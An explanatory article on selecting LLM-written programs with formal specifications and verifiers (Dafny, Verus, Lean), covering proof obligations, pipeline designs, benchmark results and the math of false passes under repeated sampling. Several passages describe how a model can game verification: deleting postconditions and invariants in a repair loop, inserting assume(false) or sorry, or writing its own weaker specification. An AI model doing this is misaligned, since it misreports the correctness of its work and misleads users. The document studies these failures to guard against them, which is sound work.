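# Formal specifications as selection targets for LLM-generated code, and what a verifier's pass does not show

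## Specifications, verifiers and sampled programs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. It gives stronger assurance than testing but has always taken more work. For example, the correctness proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to a post on the website of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

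Large language models (LLMs) can now write a program together with much of the proof that it meets its specification, and they can do so many times for the same task. Some code generation systems sample several programs, called candidates, from a model, run a verifier on each one, and keep one that passes. A verifier is a tool that checks a proof that a program meets its specification. The specification is the selection target, the criterion by which the system keeps or discards candidates. The intent is what the user wants the program to do, and the user may have written down all of it, part of it or none.

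### A contract for the maximum of a list

A formal specification for a single procedure usually takes the form of a contract with two parts. The precondition states which inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition states what must hold of its output. Suppose the user wants the largest number in a non-empty list of integers. In Dafny the contract takes up three lines under the procedure's header:

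```
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i] <= m
```

Here `s` is the list, `|s|` is its length, and `s[i]` is the element at position `i`, counting from zero. The `requires` line is the precondition that the list has at least one element. The two `ensures` lines make up the postcondition that the result `m` occurs in the list and no element exceeds it. Dafny's beginners' guide explains that the caller must establish the precondition, and the procedure's author may assume it and must establish the postcondition. A program that meets this contract could do anything with an empty list, since no caller may pass it one.

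The contract needs both `ensures` lines, because wrong programs would get through if either were missing. Together, the lines permit exactly one output for every non-empty list, and it is the one the user wanted. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a copy of a test file that comes with Dafny, has the same contract in slightly different notation and adds a lemma that the answer is unique. Suppose m1 and m2 both satisfy the postcondition for the same list. Since m1 is in the list and no element exceeds m2, m1 ≤ m2. By the same reasoning m2 ≤ m1, so the two are equal. Contracts do not always determine a single output, and often they should not. For example, a procedure that returns the *position* of the largest element can reasonably return either position for the list [7, 7].

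The usual notation for a program that meets its contract is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. Hoare introduced it in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) as P{Q}R, where Q is the program. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the triple for a present-day verifier as holding if the output satisfies Q for every input that satisfies P and on which C terminates.

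A Hoare triple expresses partial correctness, which means it constrains the final state only if the program terminates. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds one to q. Hoare proves that x = r + y × q and r < y at the end. If y = 0, the loop never ends, but the triple still holds because there is no final state to violate it. Total correctness adds a proof that the program terminates, which Dafny also requires except for loops the programmer has specially marked.

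### From program to proof obligations

A verifier does not run the program. It translates program and contract into proof obligations, which are logical formulas whose truth guarantees that the program meets the contract, and then tries to prove them. When it reports that it has discharged every obligation it was given, the program passes. A body for the maximum procedure shows how this works:

```
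{
  m := s[0];
  var k := 0;
  while k < |s|
    invariant 0 <= k <= |s|
    invariant m in s
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> s[i] <= m
  {
    if s[k] > m { m := s[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The program takes the first element as its provisional answer, then goes through the list and replaces the answer whenever it finds a larger element. The three `invariant` lines are there for the proof and do not affect what the program computes.

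Leino, Dafny's designer, sets out the translation in his lecture notes, *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*. He works backwards from the condition that should hold at the end. For each statement he computes the weakest precondition, which describes exactly the starting states from which the statement does not fail and, if it terminates, leaves the desired condition true. The rules are mechanical. For an assignment `m := e`, he replaces `m` with `e` throughout the desired condition. For two statements in a row, he computes the weakest precondition of the second and uses it as the desired condition for the first. For an `if`, the weakest precondition of one branch must hold when the test is true, and that of the other branch when it is false.

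Obligations come from the postcondition, the preconditions of any procedures the program calls, and the assertions inside the program. Dafny adds checks against run-time errors, such as an index outside the list. The first statement above produces one of these checks, since `s[0]` is valid only if position 0 exists, which the precondition guarantees.

The backward calculation cannot handle a loop by itself, because the verifier cannot determine in advance how many times the body will run. The programmer (or the model) therefore supplies a loop invariant, a condition that is true when the program reaches the loop and remains true after every iteration. Leino replaces the loop with three obligations, and for the maximum procedure a reader can check all three by hand.

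The invariant must hold when execution first reaches the loop. At that point m = s[0] and k = 0, so m is in the list, k is within bounds, and the third line holds because no position comes before 0.

One pass through the body must then preserve the invariant. After `k := k + 1`, the third line has to cover one more position, so the backward rules require two conditions before the `if`. If s[k] > m, every element up to and including position k must be at most s[k]. This holds because the earlier elements are at most m and hence below s[k]. Otherwise, every element up to and including position k must be at most m. This holds because the invariant covers the earlier elements and s[k] > m is false. The result also stays in the list, since s[k] is one of its elements.

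Lastly, the invariant must imply the postcondition when the loop stops. The loop stops when k ≥ |s|, and the invariant includes k ≤ |s|, so k = |s| and the third line covers the whole list.

Leino's notes do not cover termination. The loop terminates because |s| − k falls by one on every iteration and cannot go below zero. Dafny finds this measure without help. The expected output for the test file, Debian's *maximum.dfy.expect*, lists it just before the line "4 verified, 0 errors".

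At the start of an arbitrary loop iteration, the invariant is the verifier's only information about the values of m and k. Without the third line, the proof fails, although the program still returns the right answer for every list. In a similar example from the post on Dafny's website, a correct procedure for integer square roots does not verify until someone adds the invariant r × r ≤ N. Solvers often succeed without such annotations. In an experiment the post describes, only 83 of 326 test programs from GitHub failed to verify after the experimenters removed all the annotations.

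Wang and colleagues count only the contract and the definitions it uses as the specification. They class invariants, assertions and lemmas as scaffolding for the proof, even though an invariant looks much like a postcondition. A model can rewrite this scaffolding, unlike the contract, without changing what the proof establishes.

### Automatic solvers and checked proof terms

Dafny sends its obligations to Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. The solver searches for values that would make an obligation false, and if it can show that none exist, the obligation is true. Verus does much the same for programs in Rust, a language for low-level systems code. According to Verus's guide, it aims to prove that code satisfies its specification for all possible executions, without adding run-time checks.

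The guide's first worked example of a contract is for a function that multiplies an 8-bit integer by 8. An 8-bit integer can hold only values from −128 to 127, so Verus rejects the function until the programmer adds the precondition −16 ≤ x < 16. It then rejects any call that breaks the precondition, such as one with x = 20. The solver does this arithmetic unaided, but it usually cannot do a proof by induction, so the programmer has to write that out.

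Lean divides the work differently. It is a proof assistant, a system for stating theorems and building proofs of them, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. For the maximum example, one would define a function on lists and state a theorem that, for every non-empty list, the function's result is in the list and no element exceeds it. A person or model must then produce a proof, typically with tactics, which are small programs that construct it step by step. The finished proof is a proof term, written in the restricted language of Lean's kernel. The documentation of Rocq, another proof assistant with this design, describes the kernel as a type checker and a proof term as an expression whose type corresponds to the statement of the theorem. The kernel therefore checks a proof by checking that the term has this type.

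Users therefore don't have to trust the tactics. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that a proof can come from an arbitrarily complicated program, because the kernel still has to accept the term that the program produces. Users can also extract the term and check it without relying on the rest of Lean, which *What is the kernel?* gives as a reason for keeping the kernel small. With Dafny and Verus, by contrast, users rely on the translation into obligations and on the solver's answer. The division is not absolute, since Lean's reference manual lists the convenience and automation of SMT solvers among the project's goals. In a pipeline, the practical difference is that the model writes mostly code with a few hints for Dafny or Verus, but has to write a full proof, or tactics that generate one, for Lean.

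### Proofs over all inputs, tests over some

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected answer. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) contrasts tests, which cover finitely many inputs, with proofs, which cover all possible inputs. Suppose a candidate for the maximum task begins with `m := 0` instead of `m := s[0]`. It is correct for every list that contains a number of zero or above, returning 7 for [3, 7, 5], for example. But for [−3, −1] it returns 0 instead of −1. The program passes any test suite that has no all-negative list. A verifier rejects it at the first loop obligation because 0 may not be in the list.

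Testing every input is impractical even for short lists. There are 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28, different lists of three 32-bit integers, and Dafny's integers have no upper limit. But tests are easier to read than formulas with quantifiers, and almost anyone can see that 7 is the right output for [3, 7, 5].

### Many programs from one model

Even a good model could have produced the faulty candidate. An LLM writes a program one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each drawn token affects the probabilities of later ones, so a single different token near the start can lead to a different algorithm. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Near zero, the system picks the most probable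 token at every step and, in principle, writes the same program each time.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts from `s[0]` nine times in ten and from `0` otherwise. Ten independent samples will then include at least one faulty start with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. They will also almost certainly include a good one, which is the reason for sampling more than once.

Some of the variation comes from ambiguity in the request rather than from model error. Lahiri gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could reasonably return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one 2, or [1, 3, 4], keeping neither. The typical LLM response Lahiri shows does the first, so a user who wanted the second would get a clean program that does the wrong thing.

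A pipeline that samples a hundred programs must return one. Most of the benefit would be lost if the user had to read them all, so the pipeline needs an automatic way to choose. It can use tests or a vote among the programs' outputs. A formal specification has the advantage of covering every input that its precondition allows.

But the verifier compares the program with the specification. Nothing in that step compares the specification with the intent.

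In 1969, Hoare wrote that a program's most important property is whether it accomplishes the intentions of its user. He offered his proof techniques for cases where someone can describe those intentions rigorously. Lahiri argues that only the user can judge whether the description is right. In the workflows that Wang and colleagues study, a model writes both the contract and the proof that the program meets it, so a program can pass verification even if no user has read the contract.

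The maximum file contains a small, harmless instance of the gap. Its opening comment states in English that two "preconditions" fully specify the function, but the writer plainly meant postconditions. Dafny reports no errors because it does not check comments.

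## How a pipeline uses a specification to choose a program

How much the gap between specification and intent matters depends on who writes the specification and whether anyone can change it after the model starts writing programs. Pipelines differ on both points, but they follow variations of the same procedure.

### The basic procedure

```
Given: request R, model M, verifier V,
       N samples, K repair rounds, T seconds per verifier call

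1. Obtain a specification S for R.
2. Fix S. No later step may change it.
3. Sample N candidates from M, showing it R, S or both.
4. Run V on each candidate with S, for at most T seconds.
5. If a candidate fails, show M the error messages, take its
   revised candidate and go back to step 4, up to K times.
6. If any candidates pass, rank them and return the top one.
7. If none pass, return nothing.
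```

In step 1, the pipeline takes the request and obtains a specification, which a person may have written long before or a model may write at that point. In step 2, it saves a copy that the model cannot edit, and every later step uses that copy.

Without step 2, the repair loop can accept a faulty program. Suppose Dafny rejects the faulty maximum program that starts from `m := 0`. The model can fix it by starting from `s[0]`, but it can also delete the invariant `m in s` and the postcondition `ensures m in s`. Dafny then accepts the faulty program, because it only has to prove that no element exceeds the result. For [−3, −1], the program returns 0, which meets that condition but is not in the sequence. Deleting the two clauses may take less work than fixing the program.

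Step 3 produces N programs, each with any invariants or proof the verifier needs. Step 4 takes one program and the specification, and returns either a pass or a list of errors. It needs a time limit because a solver can run indefinitely without settling a proof obligation. *SkillForge* (2026), a system that writes verified Dafny programs, allows 30 seconds per call. The pipeline treats a timeout as a failure, even though the program may be correct. Timeouts are therefore one source of false rejections, which are programs that meet the intent but do not pass. A false pass is a program that passes but does not meet the intent.

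Step 5 produces a new candidate from a failed one and its error messages. *SkillForge* allows up to five iterations of this step. It normally samples at temperature 0 and raises the temperature to 0.3 only when repair stalls, so most of the variety among its attempts comes from the error messages. Other pipelines use the same effort to generate independent samples instead. In *AxDafny* (2026), another Dafny system, extra repair rounds kept helping for longer when the model had to write the whole program than when it only had to add proof hints to an existing one.

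Step 6 needs a rule for ties. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that many systems submit the candidate with the highest verifier score. That rule doesn't work when the verifier returns only pass or fail, because all the passing candidates have the same score. The simplest alternative is to return the first candidate that passes and stop sampling. A pipeline can also pick a passing candidate at random, prefer the behaviour that most candidates share, or prefer the fastest program.

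A contract that constrains only the output does not distinguish a fast program from one that is far too slow. *AxDafny* verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. When its developers compiled the 52 programs to Python and ran them on the contest's tests, 6 passed, 44 exceeded the time limit and 2 exceeded the memory limit. No program failed with a wrong answer, although one that ran out of time may not have reached a test it would have failed.

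Returning nothing in step 7 is also useful, because the user then knows to write the program by hand or look again at the specification.

### A specification supplied in advance

In the simplest arrangement, the model receives a finished specification and writes only the code and proof. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) named this task vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding" from an informal description. They collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Some came from existing verification benchmarks. Models wrote others from ordinary programming problems or library documentation, and also translated many specifications from one language to another.

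The pipeline gives the model a file that contains the specification and some marked holes. The model returns blocks of text for the holes. It cannot change the specification, because the pipeline inserts these blocks into the original file in every round. A script then scans the blocks for attempts to bypass the proof, and the verifier checks the file. The pipeline returns the first program that passes both checks, so it never has to choose between passing programs. If either check fails, it sends the errors back to the model. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on a difficult set of tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers.

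The script is necessary because a locked specification does not stop a model from bypassing the proof. In Dafny, the statement `assume(false)` tells the verifier to accept a falsehood, from which anything follows, so every later proof obligation succeeds. In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues also checked whether models would open a comment in one block and close it in another, which would comment out the specification in between, but no model tried this.

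Success rates differed widely by language. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best single model on Dafny, and GPT-5 was the best on Verus and Lean. The headline figures are higher than any single model's because they count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, which allowed up to 45 attempts for most tasks. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder partly because programs must handle machine-level details such as integer overflow, and that Lean is harder because models have trained mostly on mathematical theorems rather than proofs about code.

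The three languages had slightly different task sets, and some translations were poor, so the specifications could account for part of the difference. *AlgoVeri* (2026) rules this out by using identical contracts for classical algorithms in all three languages. The languages ranked in the same order, with lower rates, as the last column shows for Gemini-3 Flash.

| Language | Vericoding, best single model | Vericoding, any of nine models | *AlgoVeri*, Gemini-3 Flash |
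|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 40.3% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% | 24.7% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 7.8% |

Figures like these go out of date quickly. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best result in June 2024 on the easier task of adding annotations to existing Dafny programs was 68%. About a year later, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89% on the same programs.

A success in these experiments means a verifier pass. Bursuc and colleagues checked by hand five randomly chosen successful outputs for each language and data source. Roughly 9% had a specification that was too weak and allowed some behaviour the intent rules out. Another 15% had a poorly translated specification. So in about a quarter of these successes, the model had solved a different task from the one the benchmark's sources intended. Because the sample weights small and large sources equally, the share across the whole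 benchmark could be higher or lower.

Bursuc and colleagues point out that a flawed specification can still test whether a model can write code and a proof that satisfy it. That is fair for a benchmark, but a user whose specification is too weak may get a wrong program. They also found that, on one of the sources, adding a plain-language description to the specification did not significantly change the success rate. Since the experiment counted passes, it could not show whether the descriptions brought the programs closer to the intended behavior.

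*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) kept only three of the benchmark's Lean sources when updating the Lean results with newer models, and excluded the rest because of their specifications. Those three contain 423 tasks, compared with 2,361 in the original study's main Lean results. That study's models had solved between 12.9% and 44.2% of the tasks in each of the three.

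*Vero* (2026) uses supplied specifications for whole software repositories in Lean, with many specifications per task. It counts a task as solved only if the agent proves that the code meets all of them. A partial score could come mostly from the easy specifications, and a specification may be unproven because the code violates it, not just because the proof is missing.

### Specifications sampled separately from the programs

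Most users do not have a formal specification to supply. A model can write one from the user's request for the program, and a pipeline can keep this step separate from writing the program.

*Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (Li, Key and Ellis, 2022) describes an early design of this kind. Its results are now of historical interest because it used Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, but few later systems treat uncertainty about the specification so explicitly. For each problem, the system samples 100 candidate programs and, independently, a large set of candidate specifications. Some specifications are single tests. For a function that subtracts one list from another, a test might require that [2, 3, 1] minus [1, 1, 1] gives [1, 2, 0]. Other specifications are relations between input and output, such as requiring every element of the result to equal the difference of the corresponding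 elements.

The system checks every program against every specification by running the program, not by proof. It tests each relation on a few inputs that the model generates, so a program can appear to satisfy a relation that it breaks on some other input.

No single specification decides the outcome. For each program p, the system computes a list of features φ(p). They include the share of tests passed, the share of relations passed and the size of the program's cluster, which is the number of candidates that satisfy exactly the same specifications. Another feature is the average log probability that the model assigned to the program's tokens. A logistic regression turns the features into an estimated probability that the program is correct:

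score(p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·φ(p) + θ₀))

Li and colleagues fitted the weights θ and θ₀ on other problems, for which they had trusted tests. On a new problem, the system discards every program whose score falls below a threshold and ranks the rest by score. If no program remains, the system abstains.

A stricter threshold produces fewer wrong answers but makes the system abstain more often. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, the system could avoid all wrong answers while returning a correct program for 44.4% of the problems for which at least one of its 100 samples was correct. Since 92.1% of all problems had a correct sample, it answered about 41% of all problems and abstained on the rest. If users accepted one wrong answer in ten, the 44.4% rose to 90.7%. On MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, the corresponding figure at the same tolerance was only 43%. HumanEval's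 descriptions sometimes include example inputs and outputs, which already give the model some correct specifications.

Even when the pipeline never abstained, its top-ranked program was correct for 85.7% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 37.5% for a program picked at random from the samples.

The system samples specifications independently of the programs and applies all of them to every program, so no program can influence the specifications used to score it. But the same model writes both. If it usually interprets Lahiri's request to remove duplicates as keeping one copy of each number, most of its programs will do that and most of its specifications will require it. This agreement raises those programs' scores even if the user meant the other reading.

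As a partial remedy, the system shows the user a specification that the chosen program satisfies and that rules out as many other candidates as possible. In a study with 22 programmers, participants found these specifications more helpful for judging a program than ones taken straight from the model, though the effect was small. Li and colleagues concede that their approach can never be trusted as much as one that starts from formal specifications written by people.

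A separately written specification can also be a program. In *ALGO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a model write a slow, exhaustive solution to each problem before judging any candidates, then compared each candidate's output with the slow program's on random inputs. The approach relies on exhaustive solutions being easier to get right than efficient ones. On recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, the model's exhaustive solutions were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 41.2% for its efficient ones. The candidates could not alter the slow program, but it was itself wrong about one time in nine.

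### Contract and code written together

When a pipeline asks the model for a contract, a program and a proof in a single response, it no longer separates the specification from the code's author. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, ran an early experiment of this kind with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 on 178 tasks from MBPP. They drew up to five samples per task and counted the task as verified if any passed. The model could write any contract, or none, so it had complete control over the specification its code was checked against.

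They tried three prompts. The plainest contained only a description of the task. Another added the procedure's header and three tests. The most elaborate showed the model five similar tasks with worked solutions and told it to write the contract before the code. Two of the researchers then read every verified program and rated its postconditions as strong, weak or wrong. GPT-4 did better than PaLM-2 throughout, with these results:

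| Prompt | Verified, of 178 | Had postconditions | Strong | Weak | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 104 | 56 | 34 | 15 | 7 |
| Header and tests added | 95 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Worked examples | 114 | 114 | 103 | 3 | 8 |

The prompts had similar pass counts but produced contracts of very different strength. The plainest prompt yielded verified programs for 104 tasks, only ten fewer than the best prompt, and 48 of those programs had no postconditions. Such a contract is vacuous because every program satisfies it, so the verifier had only run-time errors and the program's own annotations to check. The number of programs with strong postconditions rose from 34 with the plainest prompt to 103 with the most elaborate. Taking five samples instead of one raised the plainest prompt's count from 58 verified tasks to 104, but that count includes the programs with empty contracts.

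A weak contract can look adequate. For the task of interleaving three sequences of equal length, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition stating that the result is three times as long as each input, so a program that returned the right number of zeros would pass. The wrong contracts are harder to notice than the weak ones, because the model misunderstood the task and wrote a program that satisfied its mistaken contract.

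These results are from 2023 models, and smaller models have since caught up. *ATLAS* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B for the purpose, and the model solved 65.8% of the same 178 tasks within five attempts, counting only programs with non-trivial specifications. The paper compares this with 53.4% for GPT-4, a gap of twelve points. But that figure matches the 95 tasks in the second row of the table, where 65 of the verified programs had no postconditions. The third row is a fairer comparison, since GPT-4 verified 64% of the tasks there, all with postconditions, and 58% with strong ones. So the small model roughly equalled GPT-4's best result, which is still impressive for its size.

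### A specification the model never sees

A pipeline can also hide the specification from the model. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Astrogator that does this for Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure remote computers. The specification is a short formal query that reads almost like English, for example `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. In the planned system, a model would draft the query from the user's request, and the user would confirm that it matches what they meant. A hand-built knowledge base supplies technical details, such as the name of the numpy package on each operating system, so users don't need to know them.

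A model then writes the program from the natural-language request alone, and the query is used only to filter the results. The verifier works out symbolically how the program would change the machine's state and compares this with the query. Because the model doesn't see the query, it can neither change it nor aim at its loopholes. This design requires a verifier that can check a program without proof annotations from the model. In Dafny, the model has to write loop invariants that lead to the postcondition, which it could hardly do without seeing the contract.

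To test Astrogator as a filter, Councilman and colleagues wrote queries by hand for 21 tasks and sampled ten programs per task from each of six models, 1,260 in all. They ran the programs on virtual machines with their own tests and found that 334 worked. Astrogator accepted 277 of these and rejected 57. Most of the false rejections came from too narrow a definition of the right answer. For example, Astrogator required the line `LC_ALL=C` in a settings file, although `LC_ALL="C"` works too.

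Astrogator accepted 70 of the 926 programs that did not work. In total, it accepted 347 programs, of which about 80% were correct, up from 27% before filtering. But 49 of the 70 false passes came from a single task, copying a file, for which none of the 60 programs was correct. Across the other 20 tasks, about 93% of accepted programs were correct. An average over tasks can therefore hide a task for which every accepted program is wrong.

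A query may leave details open on purpose, so a program can satisfy it by making assumptions, such as that a certain package is already installed. In the full design, the system would list these assumptions and ask the user to approve them. The evaluation skipped this step and accepted any program that could satisfy the query. According to Councilman and colleagues, 61 of the 70 false passes depended on assumptions that did not hold on the test machines, so an attentive user might have caught many of them. The evaluation does not show how often a model would draft a correct query, or how often users would notice a faulty one.

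### Verification during the search

All of these pipelines check only complete programs. If the third line of a fifty-line program contains a fatal error, the model still writes the other forty-seven lines before any check runs.

*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) runs the verifier while the model is still writing the program. The system builds a tree of partial programs in Dafny or Coq (now called Rocq). Each branch adds a piece of code from the model, usually one line in Dafny or one command in Coq. If the verifier cannot yet check the result, for example because the code stops halfway through a definition, the model keeps writing until the verifier can. If the code so far verifies, the system adds it to the tree with a value of +1. If it fails, the system discards it and records −1 for the partial program it extended. The method assumes that no continuation can fix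 a partial program that has failed.

To decide where to continue, the system uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also features in game-playing programs. It gives each point s in the tree the score

score(s) = p · c · √(log N_parent / N_s) + average value of s

where N_s and N_parent count the visits to s and to the point above it, c sets the strength of the exploration bonus, and p is a weight. The average favours branches that have verified so far, and the square root favours branches that the search has rarely visited. Every point also has an option to ask the model for another alternative at the same place, with a lower weight p, so that the search tends to go deeper before it goes wider. A value of +1 is optimistic, since code that verifies so far may still lead to a dead end.

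Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared methods on 15 problems, nine in Dafny and six in Coq, giving each method the same number of tokens from a 34-billion-parameter model. With 5,000 tokens, the tree search had a success rate about 30 percentage points higher than sampling whole programs. In Dafny its rate was roughly four times as high, and in Coq whole-program sampling solved nothing. A method that showed the model the verifier's errors after failed attempts, much like step 5 of the basic procedure, did worse on average than sampling from scratch. That result comes from a 2024 model with little exposure to these languages, and more recent systems such as *SkillForge* and *AxDafny* rely on repair.

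In these problems, the prompt asks in English for data types, functions and a lemma about them. The model writes all of these, including the statement of the lemma, so it writes its own specification and could prove something easier than the prompt requested. To catch this, the researchers wrote another lemma for each problem and added it to the file they gave the verifier, with a proof that only cites the model's lemma. This proof fails if the model has proved the wrong thing. The model never sees the added lemma and cannot change it.

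But the model still writes the definitions. In one problem, it must write a program that simplifies arithmetic expressions, define what makes a simplified expression optimal, and prove that the program's results are optimal. If the definition is too loose, the proof can be sound even if the results still contain additions of zero.

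## What repeated sampling does to wrong programs that pass

Sampling more programs gives a pipeline more chances to find a right one, but it also gives wrong programs more chances to pass. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly coverage, the probability that at least one of N samples is right, grows with N. On a set of maths problems, the coverage of a small Llama 3 model rose from 82.9% with 100 samples per problem to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, none of the tested methods for choosing among the answers improved by more than about one percentage point.

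Brown and colleagues argued that higher coverage directly improves results on tasks with an automatic check, such as unit tests or a Lean proof checker. When the check is a formal specification, whether this holds depends on how often wrong programs pass it.

### The success formula

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula for this. It applies to any filter that accepts or rejects candidates, whether a formal verifier, a set of unit tests or a language model acting as a judge. Let p be the probability that a candidate is right (meets the intent), t the probability that a right candidate passes, and f the probability that a wrong one passes. The probability that a candidate is right and passes is a = tp, and its overall probability of passing is s = a + f(1 − p).

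Suppose the pipeline draws candidates one at a time and returns the first that passes. It returns a right program on draw k if the first k − 1 candidates fail, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1), and candidate k is right and passes, which has probability a. Adding this up over N draws gives a geometric series:

success = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor in brackets is the probability that at least one candidate passes, and a/s is the share of passing candidates that are right. Stopping at the first candidate that passes gives the same success rate as drawing all N and picking at random from those that pass, because the first to pass in a random order is itself a random pick from all that pass. In simulations on programming contest problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that stopping early spent 5–25% less for about the same success rate.

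As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. It is easier to see what sets the ceiling by writing it as odds:

right : wrong among passing candidates = p/(1 − p) × t/f

t and f affect the ceiling only through their ratio. If proofs become harder to find by the same factor for right and wrong programs, the pipeline needs more samples to reach the ceiling, but the ceiling doesn't change.

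The table shows this calculation for a model that writes a correct program one time in five (p = 0.2) and proves 60% of its correct programs (t = 0.6).

| | f = 0 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate passes | 12% | 16% | 52% |
| At least one of 10 passes | 72% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Success with 1 sample | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Success with 10 samples | 72% | 62% | 23% |
| Precision ceiling | 100% | 75% | 23% |

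With f = 0.05, a right program is twelve times as likely to pass as a wrong one. A pass therefore raises the odds that a program is right from 1:4 to 3:1, so repeated sampling can return a right program at most 75% of the time. Ten samples already do so 62% of the time, and more samples can add at most 13 percentage points. With f = 0.5, the pipeline almost always has a verified program to return, but 77% of the programs it returns are wrong. The model's first program, taken without verification, would be right 20% of the time, compared with 23% for the programs the pipeline returns.

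Measured values can be close to those in the middle column. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) reports a system that found Dafny proofs for 72 of 103 correct programs and for 5 of 103 altered copies labelled incorrect, so t was about 0.70 and f about 0.05. It reports 93.5% precision, but half of the programs in that experiment were correct. For a model that is right one time in five, the same t and f give a ceiling of 78%. The value of f could also differ for a model's own mistakes, which may not resemble deliberate alterations.

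The formula describes one task at a time, so putting averages into it can mislead. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a small model on grade-school maths problems. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and choosing among 32 answers with a perfect filter raised this to 77.2%. When the experimenters flipped 10% of the filter's verdicts at random, the figure fell to 53.1%, and with 30% flipped it fell to 28.7%. If every problem had the average p of 0.209, and the system picked at random among accepted answers, the formula would give 70% and 38%. The real results are worse because problems differ in difficulty. When the model solves a problem only 1% of the time and 10% of verdicts are flipped, the chance of choosing a right answer is at most 8%.

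### A fault that every candidate shares

Specifications differ in quality as well. Suppose 20% of tasks have a specification so weak that f = 0.5, while the other 80% have sound specifications with f = 0. For every task, p stays at 0.2 and t at 0.6. With one sample per task, passes on weakly specified tasks make up 0.2 × 0.52 = 10.4% of all samples, and passes on soundly specified tasks make up 0.8 × 0.12 = 9.6%. The weakly specified tasks account for 52% of all passes, and only 60% of the passing programs are right.

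With ten samples per task, the pipeline returns a program for 78% of tasks, and 80% of those programs are correct. This is a great improvement for the well-specified tasks. But the share of all tasks with a wrong program has risen from 8% to 15%, and all of those tasks have weak specifications. Success on weakly specified tasks has reached its limit of 23%.

Astrogator's false passes were similarly concentrated in the file-copying task, where f was about 0.82, compared with about 0.02 across the other 20 tasks. None of the sampled copying programs was correct, so drawing more like them would only have produced more wrong programs that pass.

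Bursuc and colleagues found that roughly 9% of successful outputs had weak specifications. Weak specifications make success easier, so they probably make up a smaller share of the benchmark as a whole.

Resampling cannot remove a fault of this kind because the pipeline checks every candidate against the same specification. If the maximum contract lacks the clause `m in s`, a wrong program that starts from `m := 0` can pass on any draw. Switching models doesn't remove the fault either, since the contract accepts the same wrong programs from any model.

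Running the verifier again doesn't help much more. Repeated checks of one candidate can cancel out errors that vary between checks, such as a solver timeout that occurs on only some runs. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that if a filter gives the same verdict every time, a majority vote over any number of checks changes nothing. If a wrong program meets a weak specification, a valid proof that it does remains valid however many times it is checked.

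Errors can persist even with different judges. In the same work's data on maths answers, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of one judge raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine calls helped by up to 4.8 points.

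### Repair loops and shared misreadings

The formula assumes that candidates are independent once the task is fixed. Separate draws from the same prompt satisfy this even if the model often writes the same program, because a frequent program contributes more to p, t or f.

Repair loops break the assumption because each candidate derives from the one before, so a misreading in the first draft can survive every later round. The error messages also steer the model towards whatever the specification accepts. Suppose a wrong program meets a weak contract but fails at first because it lacks a loop invariant. The verifier reports an error, the model adds the invariant, and the wrong program passes. In this way f can rise from round to round while p stays the same, and rates measured on first drafts no longer apply.

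The formula still applies to repair chains if the pipeline starts them separately, because they are then independent and each whole chain can count as one draw. Then a is the probability that a chain ends in a correct program that passes, and s is the probability that it ends in any program that passes.

It isn't clear that repair is a better use of a budget than resampling. *AlgoVeri* found that repair did not significantly beat plain resampling in Dafny, Verus or Lean, and that fifteen rounds of repair often did worse. *AxDafny* found more benefit from extra rounds, so the better choice probably depends on the model and the tasks. Both comparisons count passes, so they do not measure how repair affects f.

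Candidates and filter can also share an error when the same model produces both. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Trap* with programs and model-written tests. They added one misleading sentence to each problem description but did not change the hidden tests that decided whether a program was right. For the maximum task, such a sentence might suggest that the numbers are never negative. A model that relies on it may start from `m := 0` and also write no test with an all-negative list.

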